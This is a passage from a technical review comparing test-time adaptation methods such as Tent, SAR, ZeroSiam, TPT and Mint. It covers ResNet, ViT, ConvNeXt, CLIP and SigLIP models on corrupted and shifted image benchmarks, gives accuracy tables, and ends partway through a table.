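### Small batches, mixed corruptions and sorted labels

Niu and colleagues built a harder test setting for each of the three conditions that distort batch statistics. In the mixed setting, 750,000 images from all 15 corruptions arrive in one shuffled stream. In the sorted setting, the images of one corruption arrive class by class, so each batch of 64 contains only one or two classes. In the third setting, images arrive one at a time. All accuracies below are for corruption severity 5.

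| Backbone and setting | Unadapted | Tent | SAR | SAR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50, batch norm** | | | | |
| Mixed | 18.0% | 2.3% | – | – |
| Sorted | 18.0% | 2.1% | – | – |
| One at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| **ResNet-50, group norm** | | | | |
| Mixed | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| Sorted | 30.6% | 22.0% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| One at a time | 30.6% | 21.5% | 34.5% | 53.8% |
| **ViT-Base** | | | | |
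| Mixed | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% | 61.2% |
| Sorted | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| One at a time | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% | 67.4% |

The batch-normalized network failed in all three settings. Larger batches helped on the mixed stream, but with 1,024 images per batch, Tent still reached only 16.4%, below the unadapted model.

Tent's accuracy on ViT-Base barely changed with sorting (47.3%) or single-image batches (47.7%) from its 47.9% on shuffled batches. The group-normalized ResNet-50 also did only slightly worse in those settings, although Tent already harmed it on shuffled batches. The two ResNets differ in training recipe as well as normalization, so normalization may not explain every difference between their results.

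Tent lowered ViT-Base's overall accuracy only on the mixed stream, where it also lowered the accuracy of every other backbone that Chen and colleagues tested. Accuracy fell from 22.9% to 7.1% on ViT-Small, from 31.3% to 6.7% on Swin-Tiny and from 34.7% to 27.8% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The stream is 15 times as long as a run on one corruption and has no resets, so a collapse ruins many more predictions.

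Length alone doesn't cause the failure, however. Hu and colleagues ran the same mixed stream at three severities:

| Severity | ViT-Base, unadapted | Tent | SAR | SAR's absolute gain | SAR's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.8% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 16.9 points | 37% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 22.0 points | 39% |
| 5 | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% | 27.2 points | 39% |

At severities 3 and 4, plain Tent was within 0.6 points of SAR, but at severity 5 it collapsed. This fits the jump in redundancy between severities 4 and 5. SAR's absolute gain shrank under milder corruption because there were fewer errors to correct, but its gain relative to the number of errors hardly changed.

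The pattern did not hold for the group-normalized ResNet-50, where SAR's relative gain fell from 11% at severity 5 to 7% at severity 3. Easier images are also only a partial substitute for a stronger model, as with the mild corruptions of CIFAR-10-C.

The longest test ran through all 15 corruptions without resets, with images sorted by label. On ViT-Base, Tent reached 32.5% accuracy on Gaussian noise, the first corruption, but collapsed on the next and never recovered, averaging 2.3% overall. SAR averaged 60.9%, SAR2 63.4%, and ROID, which continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones, 56.8%. A method that is stable on one backbone may fail on another. On the group-normalized ResNet-50, SAR averaged 27.4%, below the unadapted model's 30.6%, while ROID reached 39.6% and SAR2 49.3%.

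### What the stabilized methods change

SAR still minimizes entropy but changes which images contribute and how it updates the model. It skips images whose entropy is above 40% of the maximum, about 2.76 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because these include many of the images that produce very large gradients. In one run with the group-normalized ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise, only about a quarter of the images passed this filter.

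For the remaining images, SAR makes a sharpness-aware update. It moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises entropy fastest, calculates the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favors solutions where a small change in the parameters barely affects entropy, so one noisy batch is less likely to make the model collapse. SAR also freezes the last layers and restores the original parameters if average entropy falls low enough to suggest collapse.

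The filter accounted for most of the improvement on ViT-Base in the mixed setting. It raised accuracy from Tent's 16.5% to 55.2%, and sharpness-aware updates raised it to 57.1%. Limiting the size of the gradient worked less well. On shot noise, limits strict enough to prevent collapse left accuracy only slightly above the unadapted level.

Hu and colleagues tested RDumb, the filter-and-reset method that Press and colleagues used, on the same mixed stream, where it reached 56.6%. Simple safeguards can thus account for most of the difference between harm and a large gain.

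SAR2 adds penalties for redundancy and inequity. It keeps a running average embedding for each class and applies the penalties to those averages, so it works even when images arrive one at a time. In that setting, ViT-Base reached 67.4% accuracy with SAR2, compared with 56.3% with SAR.

Not all of that improvement belongs to entropy minimization. Niu and colleagues also adapted models by reducing redundancy alone, with shuffled images and one corruption at a time:

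| Backbone | Starting accuracy | Tent | Redundancy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | 31.5% | 42.6% | 32.9% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, group norm | 30.6% | 25.1% | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| ViT-Base | 29.9% | 47.9% | 52.5% | 60.9% |

On ViT-Base, reducing redundancy alone worked better than Tent, and adding entropy minimization gained another 8.4 points. On the group-normalized ResNet-50, adding entropy minimization to redundancy reduction gained only 1.6 points. SAR2's large gain on the ResNet is therefore weak evidence for entropy minimization, while the evidence on ViT-Base is stronger.

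SEVA changes the loss to an upper bound on the average entropy over many slightly perturbed versions of each image's embedding. The bound has a closed form, so the model does not need to process the perturbed versions. SEVA also uses this bound to filter images.

On sorted images, the new loss alone raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 47.6% to 61.0%, and the filter alone raised it to 54.9%. On the group-normalized ResNet-50, the loss alone raised accuracy only from 24.6% to 28.2%, while the filter alone raised it to 39.5%. The full method reached 63.4% on ViT-Base and 42.1% on the ResNet. Filtering out bad updates seems to matter most on the ResNet, while the transformer also benefits from the better loss.

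Chen and colleagues took another approach with ZeroSiam. They placed a small linear layer before the classifier, so that each image gets two predictions: p, which passes through the new layer, and q, which bypasses it. The loss is

L = H(p) + KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)

where KL measures how far one distribution is from the other, and q acts as a fixed target. The new layer starts out changing nothing, so p equals q, the KL terms have no gradient, and the first step is the same as a plain entropy step. As p becomes more confident than q, the KL terms pull it back. A model that tries to lower its entropy through a simple shortcut, such as favoring one class everywhere, therefore pays a growing penalty.

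ZeroSiam kept average accuracy above the unadapted level for all five backbones in every setting. Its largest advantages over Tent were on the networks that Tent harmed. On the mixed stream, for example, Swin-Tiny reached 39.3% with ZeroSiam and 6.7% with Tent. Tent's poor results on these networks therefore do not show that the networks' remaining errors cannot be corrected.

### Correct guesses and stability

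Press and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 gained almost as much from Tent when they removed every image it initially classified correctly. Chen and colleagues ran a harsher version of this test on the newer backbones. For each corruption at severity 5, they adapted the model using only the images it had misclassified, one at a time, then measured its accuracy on the full set.

Tent improved ViT-Base on seven corruptions even when it adapted only to images that the model had initially misclassified. On defocus blur, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 56.5%. On the other eight corruptions, accuracy fell below 2%. When the same model adapted to all the images, one at a time, accuracy fell that low only on shot noise. Initially correct predictions may therefore be unnecessary for improving accuracy but important for preventing collapse.

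ZeroSiam averaged 64.5% on ViT-Base in this test, about the same as when it adapted to all the images. This supports the view that adaptation depends more on the overall arrangement of the embeddings than on whether each prediction is correct.

### ConvNeXt-Base, corruption by corruption

ConvNeXt-Base had the highest unadapted accuracy of any backbone in these papers, 47.7% at severity 5. Its training used only ImageNet, but it included modern techniques such as randomly erasing parts of images. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on it with sorted images:

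| Corruption | Severity 3, unadapted | Severity 3, Tent | Severity 5, unadapted | Severity 5, Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 71.1% | 73.4% | 52.3% | 26.3% |
| Shot noise | 69.8% | 73.5% | 52.7% | 11.9% |
| Impulse noise | 72.4% | 74.4% | 52.3% | 36.9% |
| Defocus blur | 55.2% | 66.8% | 31.7% | 31.1% |
| Glass blur | 36.6% | 61.6% | 18.7% | 12.7% |
| Motion blur | 64.3% | 71.4% | 42.5% | 14.6% |
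| Zoom blur | 52.8% | 64.2% | 38.1% | 5.1% |
| Snow | 63.2% | 22.6% | 54.2% | 7.8% |
| Frost | 64.0% | 39.5% | 58.3% | 5.3% |
| Fog | 66.0% | 76.8% | 50.6% | 6.6% |
| Brightness | 79.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Contrast | 75.8% | 78.9% | 56.8% | 67.6% |
| Elastic distortion | 69.1% | 76.8% | 32.2% | 1.5% |
| Pixelation | 68.5% | 75.6% | 39.2% | 68.4% |
| JPEG compression | 71.9% | 75.8% | 60.4% | 65.8% |
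| **Average** | **65.4%** | **67.5%** | **47.7%** | **29.4%** |

Good initial accuracy didn't prevent ConvNeXt-Base from collapsing under Tent. At severity 5, Tent lowered its accuracy on 11 of the 15 corruptions. Several of the worst failures were on corruptions that the model had handled fairly well before adaptation, including frost, where accuracy fell from 58.3% to 5.3%. ViT-Base, which started 17.8 points lower on average, gained 17.4 points from Tent in the same setting.

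Despite these failures, Tent improved accuracy on 13 corruptions at severity 3, raising their average from 65.6% to 73.1% and reducing errors by 22%. On pixelation, it removed 48% of the model's errors. Large losses on snow and frost limited the overall gain to 2.1 points.

Too high a learning rate may explain part of the damage. Niu and colleagues list learning rates for ResNets and ViTs but none for ConvNeXt. Both listed rates are at least ten times the rate Chen and colleagues used for Tent on ConvNeXt-Tiny. With that smaller rate, Tent lowered ConvNeXt-Tiny's average accuracy on sorted images only from 34.7% to 33.2%. On snow, its accuracy fell from 44.5% to 41.6%, while ConvNeXt-Base's fell from 54.2% to 7.8%.

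The smaller rate did not remove the problem. ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy on glass blur fell from 11.0% to 4.2%, and on pixelation from 17.7% to 10.7%. Swin-Tiny did worse. Its average accuracy fell from 31.3% to 24.0%, and its accuracy on fog fell from 47.7% to 11.3%. Like ConvNeXt-Base, both networks improved on brightness, contrast and JPEG compression.

ZeroSiam raised average accuracy on the same sorted images to 50.3% for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 50.4% for Swin-Tiny. SAR helped much less, reaching 35.2% and 28.5% respectively. Niu and colleagues did not run a stabilized method on ConvNeXt-Base, so it is unknown how much of the lost accuracy such a method would recover.

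ConvNeXt-Tiny's tendency to collapse seems more likely to come from its architecture, training recipe or learning rate than from weak initial performance. Chen and colleagues describe it as a weaker model whose low accuracy makes its entropy gradients less reliable, but it had the highest unadapted accuracy of their five backbones. The more accurate ConvNeXt-Base was also prone to collapse.

### Whether size or pretraining reduces the gain

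ViT-Small and ViT-Base give the closest comparison of model size because both checkpoints come from the same family and were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ViT-Base started with higher accuracy and gained more from Tent and ZeroSiam on both measures. On shuffled images, ZeroSiam removed 47% of ViT-Base's errors, compared with 34% of ViT-Small's.

Part of the difference in average gain between ViT-Small and ViT-Base came from noise. ViT-Small was right on only about 2% of noisy images, and Tent reduced this to about 0.5%, while ViT-Base improved greatly on two of the three noise types. On frost, however, ViT-Small improved from 19.2% to 37.1% and ViT-Base collapsed. Tent probably used a smaller learning rate on ViT-Small, which could explain both ViT-Small's smaller average gain and its better result on frost.

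Pretraining on more data did not make adaptation redundant either. The two ViTs gained more from ZeroSiam than the three backbones trained only on ImageNet, and only the ViTs gained more than two points from Tent. These differences could be due to architecture rather than pretraining, since no two checkpoints differed only in pretraining data. Still, they are consistent with the result for the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt, which kept most of its gain from the entropy step.

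Among the three backbones without extra pretraining, ZeroSiam removed a smaller share of errors as starting accuracy rose, from 26% on the group-normalized ResNet-50 to 18% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. But their starting accuracies were within about four points of one another, a very narrow range for inferring a trend.

Severity affected plain and stabilized methods differently on ViT-Base. Chen and colleagues adapted it to sorted images at three levels:

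| Severity | Unadapted | Tent | Tent's gain | ZeroSiam | ZeroSiam's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 76.8% | 8.9 points (28%) | 78.9% | 11.0 points (34%) |
| 3 | 53.8% | 69.5% | 15.7 points (34%) | 74.1% | 20.3 points (44%) |
| 5 | 29.9% | 47.3% | 17.4 points (25%) | 64.1% | 34.2 points (49%) |

Tent's relative gain peaked at severity 3, which could happen if very easy images left little to sharpen and very hard ones caused collapse. ZeroSiam's relative gain kept rising with severity, so the drop in Tent's gain at severity 5 came from instability rather than from a lack of correctable errors. Both methods removed more than a quarter of the errors even at severity 1, but the baseline is suspiciously low, and the gains might be smaller with a well-configured ViT-Base.

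Niu and colleagues also tested ImageNet-R. Tent raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 43.1% to 45.2% with sorted images, but lowered it to 40.5% with one image at a time. Liu and colleagues had seen a similarly small effect from Tent on a ViT-B/32. Here, too, adaptation could improve accuracy much more than Tent did. SAR raised ViT-Base to 52.0% with sorted images and 53.1% with one image at a time, and SAR2 raised it to 56.2% and 62.8%.

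These results cover backbones of up to about 90 million parameters. None of the three papers adapted ViT-Large, ConvNeXt V2 or the newer self-supervised models DINOv2 and DINOv3. The larger EfficientNet-L2 gained from entropy minimization, but it uses batch normalization. Rusak and colleagues improved a small DINO transformer, but they adapted it with DINO's own objective. Neither result shows how Tent would behave on a large layer-normalized model that is already accurate on severely corrupted images.

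## Tests on CLIP and SigLIP

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. Its developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on a large collection of captioned images. Each encoder turns its input into a vector of length one, and training brought the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled examples of the classes.

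A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. If z is the image vector and t_k is the caption vector for class k, the probability of that class is

q_k = exp(z·t_k / τ) / Σ_c exp(z·t_c / τ)

The temperature τ is small, so slight differences in similarity become large differences in probability. With two classes and τ = 0.01, similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 become probabilities of 88% and 12%.

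Tent can minimize the entropy of these probabilities as it would any others. In the studies below, it updates only the scale and shift parameters in the image encoder and keeps the text encoder fixed. As with other vision transformers, any change in accuracy comes from the entropy step.

### Tent on CLIP's image encoder

In *CLIPTTA*, Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent online on a CLIP ViT-B/16, with batches of 128 images and ten gradient steps per batch. The table is sorted by CLIP's accuracy before adaptation. Results on the corrupted sets (those ending in "-C", except VisDA-C) are averages over the 15 corruptions at severity 5.

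| Dataset | Unadapted | Tent | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 24.8% | 15.5% | −9.3 | −12% |
| ImageNet-C | 25.5% | 17.6% | −7.9 | −11% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 35.2% | 31.4% | −3.8 | −6% |
| Textures (DTD) | 44.1% | 43.1% | −1.0 | −2% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8% | 51.3% | 3.5 | 7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.8% | 43.7% | −4.1 | −8% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 48.3% | 58.4% | 10.1 | 20% |
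| CIFAR-10-C | 60.2% | 56.4% | −3.8 | −10% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.8% | 60.2% | −0.6 | −2% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 62.3% | 63.1% | 0.8 | 2% |
| Human actions (UCF101) | 64.7% | 68.0% | 3.3 | 9% |
| Car models | 65.5% | 63.0% | −2.5 | −7% |
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 66.5% | −0.2 | −1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 72.9% | 4.8 | 15% |
| Flowers | 70.7% | 71.3% | 0.6 | 2% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 79.4% | 5.4 | 21% |
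| OfficeHome | 82.5% | 83.4% | 0.9 | 5% |
| Food | 84.8% | 86.5% | 1.7 | 11% |
| VisDA-C (3D renderings and photographs) | 87.1% | 89.3% | 2.2 | 17% |
| Pets | 88.4% | 89.5% | 1.1 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 94.9% | 5.6 | 52% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 92.2% | 93.8% | 1.6 | 21% |
| PACS | 96.1% | 96.6% | 0.5 | 13% |

Tent helped on all ten datasets where CLIP's initial accuracy was above 68% and hurt on all four where it was below 45%. Results were mixed in between. This fits the idea that entropy minimization needs good initial predictions, and there is no sign that it stops helping when accuracy is already about 90%. But the table compares datasets with the model fixed, so it doesn't directly measure what a stronger model would gain.

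The loss on ImageNet-Sketch may be smaller than it looks. The unadapted accuracy of 47.8% matches the figure for ImageNet-A, and two other studies report about 46% for the same CLIP model on ImageNet-Sketch. If 47.8% is a copying error, Tent lost about 2.5 points.

Ten steps per batch is also high, since Tent normally takes one. At this batch size, it means about 3,900 steps per corruption on ImageNet-C, and Press and colleagues found that accuracy eventually falls in long runs. But run length can't explain all of the losses, because the largest was on the aircraft images, which fill only 27 batches. SAR, a stabilized variant of Tent, raised accuracy by about 8 points on each of the three corrupted sets (to 33.6% on ImageNet-C). The entropy objective can therefore help CLIP on corrupted images if something prevents collapse.

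Tent became much less accurate when its batches included images from outside ImageNet's classes. Lafon and colleagues added 128 such images, all pictures of scenes, to each batch of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on the ImageNet photographs fell to 12.4% with Tent and to 58.8% with SAR.

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, got slightly better results from Tent, but only on uncorrupted images and the ImageNet variants:

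| CLIP model and dataset | Unadapted | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 68.4% | 72.2% |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-A | 49.2% | 51.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-V2 | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-R | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-Sketch | 44.9% | 45.4% |

Some of these gains probably come from better captions. Bao and colleagues ran Tent with seven caption templates averaged together for each class, such as "a bad photo of the goldfish", while the unadapted model appears to use only one. In their tests on corrupted images, the seven templates alone added 1.3 to 2.4 points. The templates could easily account for the gains of about half a point on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, where Tent itself may even have lowered accuracy. The 4.3-point gain on ImageNet-R is harder to attribute to the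 templates, especially since Lafon and colleagues found a similar one.

### Whether entropy suits a contrastively trained model

Lafon and colleagues attribute Tent's failures to a mismatch between its entropy loss and CLIP's contrastive pretraining. During pretraining, CLIP learns to match each image in a batch to its own caption and not to the others. Tent instead minimizes entropy for each image separately, which pushes the image toward its leading class even if the model already assigns nearly every other image in the batch to that class.

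The proposed alternative is a soft contrastive loss. Each image contributes the caption of its predicted class, so a batch of 128 images supplies 128 captions, many duplicated. For each image, the method computes a softmax over these captions instead of the full list of classes, and minimizes the entropy of the result. A class that the model predicts for 30 images therefore appears 30 times in the softmax, while classes it never predicts are left out. The full loss also has a term that matches captions to images, but it wasn't used in the main experiments.

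This is still a form of entropy minimization, and the mathematics shows how close it is to Tent. For two classes a and b, the gradient that Lafon and colleagues derive simplifies to Tent's gradient multiplied by

N_a N_b / (N_a q_a + N_b q_b)²

where N_a and N_b are the numbers of images in the batch assigned to each class. If the classes split the batch evenly, this factor is exactly 1 and the two losses give the same update. If 127 of the 128 images go to class a, an image with a probability of 0.9 for a gets a factor of about 0.01. The one image assigned to b, with a probability of 0.9 for b, gets 0.69. The loss thus almost stops pushing images into a class that already has too many, which should slow a collapse.

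Lafon and colleagues also argue that the loss can correct a wrong prediction by drawing on other images in the batch. This is possible only with three or more classes. With two, the factor is never negative, so the update still favors the leading class. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 for three classes, and the batch has 1, 10 and 5 images assigned to them. The upward push on the second class's logit is then about four times as large as the push on the first's. This helps if the second class is correct, but the loss contains no information about whether it is.

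CLIPTTA, the full method, adds a term that rewards varied predictions across the batch and a memory of earlier confident images. An ablation adds these parts one at a time:

| Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 68.1% | 35.2% | 66.7% | 25.5% |
| Tent | 72.9% | 31.4% | 66.5% | 17.6% |
| Soft contrastive loss alone | 74.2% | 50.8% | 68.8% | 40.3% |
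| With the variety term | 74.9% | 52.4% | 69.1% | 38.6% |
| With the variety term and memory (CLIPTTA) | 75.3% | 52.6% | 69.6% | 41.1% |

The new loss accounts for most of the improvement over Tent, but the ablation doesn't show that the loss works because it resembles CLIP's pretraining. The ablation also leaves out Tent with the variety term, which might have prevented much of the collapse by itself. Ma and colleagues got a large gain on an ordinary vision transformer by correcting for overused classes, without any contrastive training. Another useful control would be the soft contrastive loss on an ordinary classifier. If it helped just as much there, the match with pretraining would be irrelevant.

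The results also suggest that Tent's problem is class balance. The new loss beat Tent by 19 to 23 points on the corrupted sets, where Tent made the model worse, but by only 1 to 2 points on the clean ones. If entropy were fundamentally mismatched with CLIP, Tent should have trailed by more on the clean images too.

### Tuning the prompt instead

Most work on adapting CLIP leaves the normalization layers alone. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), from 2022, changes the text prompt, the words "a photo of a" that come before each class name. It treats the vectors for those words as adjustable parameters and handles one image at a time:

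1. It makes 63 altered copies of the image with AugMix and adds a lightly processed version of the original.
2. CLIP classifies all 64 views, and TPT keeps the 10% with the lowest entropy.
3. TPT averages the predictions for these views and takes a gradient step on the prompt to lower the entropy of the average.
4. CLIP classifies the original image with the new prompt, and TPT then restores the old one.

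The objective comes from MEMO. TPT therefore tests whether lowering entropy helps a strong model, but says nothing about updating γ and β.

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the TTA-VLM benchmark because earlier papers had often copied baseline results from one another and used different prompts and checkpoints. The benchmark runs 15 methods, not including Tent, under the same conditions. Eight adapt to each image separately, and seven carry information from one image to the next. The 15 datasets are ImageNet, four of its variants (V2, R, A and Sketch) and ten narrower ones, covering subjects such as pets, aircraft and satellite images. Many newer methods were little better than TPT.

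The benchmark also covers SigLIP, which has the same two-encoder design as CLIP. SigLIP's training loss applies a sigmoid function to each image–caption pair separately, whereas CLIP's compares each image with all the captions in the batch. The table gives average accuracy before and after TPT.

| Model | ImageNet and variants | Gain | Specialized datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 44.19% / 47.21% | 3.02 (5%) | 55.84% / 57.80% | 1.96 (4%) |
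| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.68% / 53.14% | 2.46 (5%) | 59.85% / 60.44% | 0.59 (1%) |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 59.10% / 62.42% | 3.32 (8%) | 63.71% / 64.85% | 1.14 (3%) |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 69.01% / 69.87% | 0.86 (3%) | 73.89% / 74.12% | 0.23 (1%) |

On the ImageNet sets, CLIP's ViT-B/16 started 15 points above CLIP's ResNet-50 and gained more from TPT, in both absolute and relative terms. SigLIP (last row) gained only 0.86 points, compared with 3.02 for the ResNet-50 (first row), but these two models differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so the smaller gain alone doesn't show that the benefit fades as models improve.

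The fairer comparison is between the two ViT-B/16 models, where the gain did fall, from 3.32 points with CLIP to 0.86 with SigLIP. This could mean that SigLIP has less to gain from lower entropy. But Sheng and colleagues kept each method's recommended settings, and TPT was designed for CLIP, so its step size may be wrong for SigLIP's prompt.

### Large gains on SigLIP from other methods

Two other methods in the benchmark help separate these explanations. TPS uses the same loss as TPT, the entropy of the averaged prediction, but shifts the caption vectors directly instead of tuning the prompt. ZERO does no optimization. It keeps the most confident views and predicts the most common top class among them. Because it changes no parameters, it could also work on a model available only through an API.

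| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B/16: unadapted / TPT / TPS / ZERO | SigLIP ViT-B/16: unadapted / TPT / TPS / ZERO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.72 / 68.94 / 68.83 / 69.28 | 75.69 / 76.43 / 78.05 / 77.60 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.84 / 63.38 / 63.68 / 64.16 | 68.43 / 69.25 / 70.92 / 70.97 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.99 / 77.13 / 76.98 / 77.38 | 89.30 / 89.86 / 91.50 / 90.48 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.80 / 54.75 / 58.19 / 59.77 | 45.05 / 46.73 / 58.53 / 61.81 |
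| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.15 / 47.92 / 48.24 / 48.59 | 66.57 / 67.09 / 67.73 / 66.48 |
| Average | 59.10 / 62.42 / 63.18 / 63.84 | 69.01 / 69.87 / 73.35 / 73.47 |

ZERO raised SigLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 45.05% to 61.81%, which removed 31% of its errors. TPT, which uses the same kind of altered views, added only 1.68 points. SigLIP could evidently recognize many of the objects it had missed, because it gave the right answer on enough of the views where its predictions were most confident. A small gain from TPT is therefore poor evidence that a strong model has no correctable mistakes left.

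TPS, which provides more direct evidence about entropy minimization, lowered SigLIP's average error by 14%, compared with 10% for CLIP. Its relative gain was larger on SigLIP for every dataset except the sketches. On ImageNet-R, where SigLIP was already 89% accurate, TPS removed 21% of the remaining errors. Minimizing entropy thus worked at least as well on the stronger model when it could adjust the right parameters. TPT's weak results on SigLIP are probably due more to the prompt or the step size than to entropy.

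This generalizes only to a limited extent, because ImageNet-A accounted for about three-quarters of ZERO's average improvement on SigLIP. SigLIP was unusually weak on that set, where it started below CLIP despite being 8 to 20 points ahead on the other four. Without ImageNet-A, ZERO's average gain was 1.4 points on SigLIP and 2.9 on CLIP.

ZERO also did badly on some specialized datasets. SigLIP's accuracy fell from 41.33% to 24.48% on satellite images and from 40.68% to 34.05% on aircraft. TPT was the only one of the eight methods that improved SigLIP's average accuracy over all ten specialized datasets. Altering copies of an image may destroy the small details that distinguish one aircraft from another, in which case a confident vote among the copies lowers accuracy.

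### Does the entropy step add anything to averaging?

TPT uses 64 views to choose a prompt but only one of them for the final prediction. *USE* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if the final prediction uses the other views too.

They first reinterpreted TPT's loss. Let p be the averaged prediction and q a copy of it that the optimizer treats as constant. The reverse cross-entropy, −Σ p_c log q_c, has the same gradient as the entropy of p at the starting point, because the one extra term in the entropy's gradient is zero when probabilities sum to one, as they always do here. TPT usually takes a single step, so the two losses usually give the same update. In effect, TPT trains the model to agree more strongly with its own averaged prediction.

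This suggests replacing q with a better guess. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the original image is sometimes more reliable than the altered views, but TPT gives it little or no weight. Their self-ensembling rule gives the original between 30% and 70% of the total weight, depending on how confident CLIP is about it compared with the altered views. USE applies this rule both to form q and to make the final prediction.

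The table below shows the effects of the update and the averaging separately for CLIP's ViT-B/16. Each cell gives the average accuracy on the five ImageNet sets, then on the ten specialized sets.

| Update to the prompt | Predict from the original image | Average the confident views equally | Self-ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.12 / 63.67 | 64.45 / 63.95 | 63.65 / 65.02 |
| Entropy (TPT) | 62.37 / 64.84 | 64.26 / 64.03 | 64.26 / 64.60 |
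| Reverse cross-entropy with the better guess | 62.13 / 65.30 | 64.45 / 64.68 | 64.18 / 65.35 |

When CLIP predicts from the original image, the entropy step adds 3.25 points on the ImageNet sets. Averaging the confident views without the entropy step adds 5.33 points. Doing both gives accuracy 0.19 points lower than averaging alone. So the views alone can provide nearly all of TPT's gain on these datasets, and the entropy step is an indirect way of getting it.

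With self-ensembling, the entropy step still adds 0.61 points on the ImageNet sets but lowers the score on the specialized sets by 0.42. The modified loss adds 0.53 points on the ImageNet sets and 0.33 on the specialized ones. These gains are small for an optimization that requires gradients through the text encoder.

In the earlier MEMO experiments, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues' gradient step beat simple averaging by 5.9 points on ImageNet-A with the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt. However, they averaged over all the altered copies, while Jiang and colleagues kept only the confident ones, which is a much stronger baseline. MEMO also updates every weight, so it can make changes that a new prompt can't. The overlap with averaging is therefore a finding about prompt tuning on CLIP, and it may not apply to Tent, which uses only one view of each image.

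### Heavy corruption and a larger CLIP

TTA-VLM contains no artificially corrupted images. Bao and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing TPT, ZERO and their own method, Mint, on three CLIP models with images corrupted at severity 5. TPT started from a single caption template, while ZERO and Mint used seven, so TPT needs a different baseline from the other two.

| Model and dataset | One template | TPT | Seven templates | ZERO | Mint |
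|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10-C | 59.0% | 62.8% | 61.4% | 65.3% | 71.0% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | 35.8% | 36.0% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 44.1% |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet-C | 39.6% | 41.1% | 41.6% | 40.9% | 47.0% |

Even the large ViT-L/14 classifies only about 40% of badly corrupted images correctly. ConvNeXt-Base, which was trained on ImageNet alone, gets 47.7% right, although it had the advantage of learning the 1,000 classes from labeled examples. Pretraining on captions makes a model good at recognizing drawings and other renditions, but evidently doesn't make it robust to noise and blur.

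ZERO's advantage disappeared on two of the three benchmarks. On ImageNet-C, it raised the ViT-L/14's accuracy on low-contrast images from 34.5% to 44.9% but lowered it on Gaussian noise from 29.1% to 24.1%. Altering a noisy image further probably leaves few views that CLIP can recognize. TPT's results were also uneven. On Gaussian noise, it raised the ViT-B/32's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 35.5% to 42.9% but lowered the ViT-B/16's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 19.7% to 17.3%.

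Mint updates the same kind of parameters as Tent, but with a different objective. Bao and colleagues found that as corruption gets worse, image vectors become more alike, even across classes. They measured how far each class's average vector lies from the overall average. Across corruption types and severities, this between-class variance correlated with accuracy at 0.93 to 0.98.

A simplified two-class model shows why this might happen. Each image's features consist of a class signal of strength |μ|, d irrelevant features such as the background, a corruption pattern δ that all the images share, and m features of random noise. Corruption of severity s scales the last two. After normalization to length one, the between-class variance is

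|μ|² / (|μ|² + d + s²(|δ|² + m))

The class signal itself doesn't weaken as s grows, but it makes up a smaller and smaller share of the vector.

Mint therefore adjusts the scale and shift parameters to increase the between-class variance, using CLIP's own predictions in place of labels. It keeps running averages of the class vectors and gradients so it can work with one image at a time. It also moves each caption vector toward the average image vector for its class, so not all of the gain comes from the normalization layers. Compared with the seven-template baseline, Mint removed 25% of the errors on CIFAR-10-C, 11% on CIFAR-100-C and 9% on ImageNet-C.

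The ViT-L/14 results show that a large CLIP model still makes many correctable errors on heavily corrupted images. Bao and colleagues ran Tent on this model only with clean ImageNet photographs, so we can't tell from these results whether Tent could correct those errors.

### Models that have already had extra training

Adaptation might help less if a developer has already tuned CLIP on labeled data. Sheng and colleagues tested three such models on the ten specialized datasets. CoOp learns a better text prompt from 16 labeled ImageNet pictures per class. MaPLe learns prompts for both encoders from the same amount of data. TeCoA retrains the image encoder on ImageNet to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause mistakes.

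| Model | Unadapted | TPT | Gain | TPT's gain on plain CLIP |
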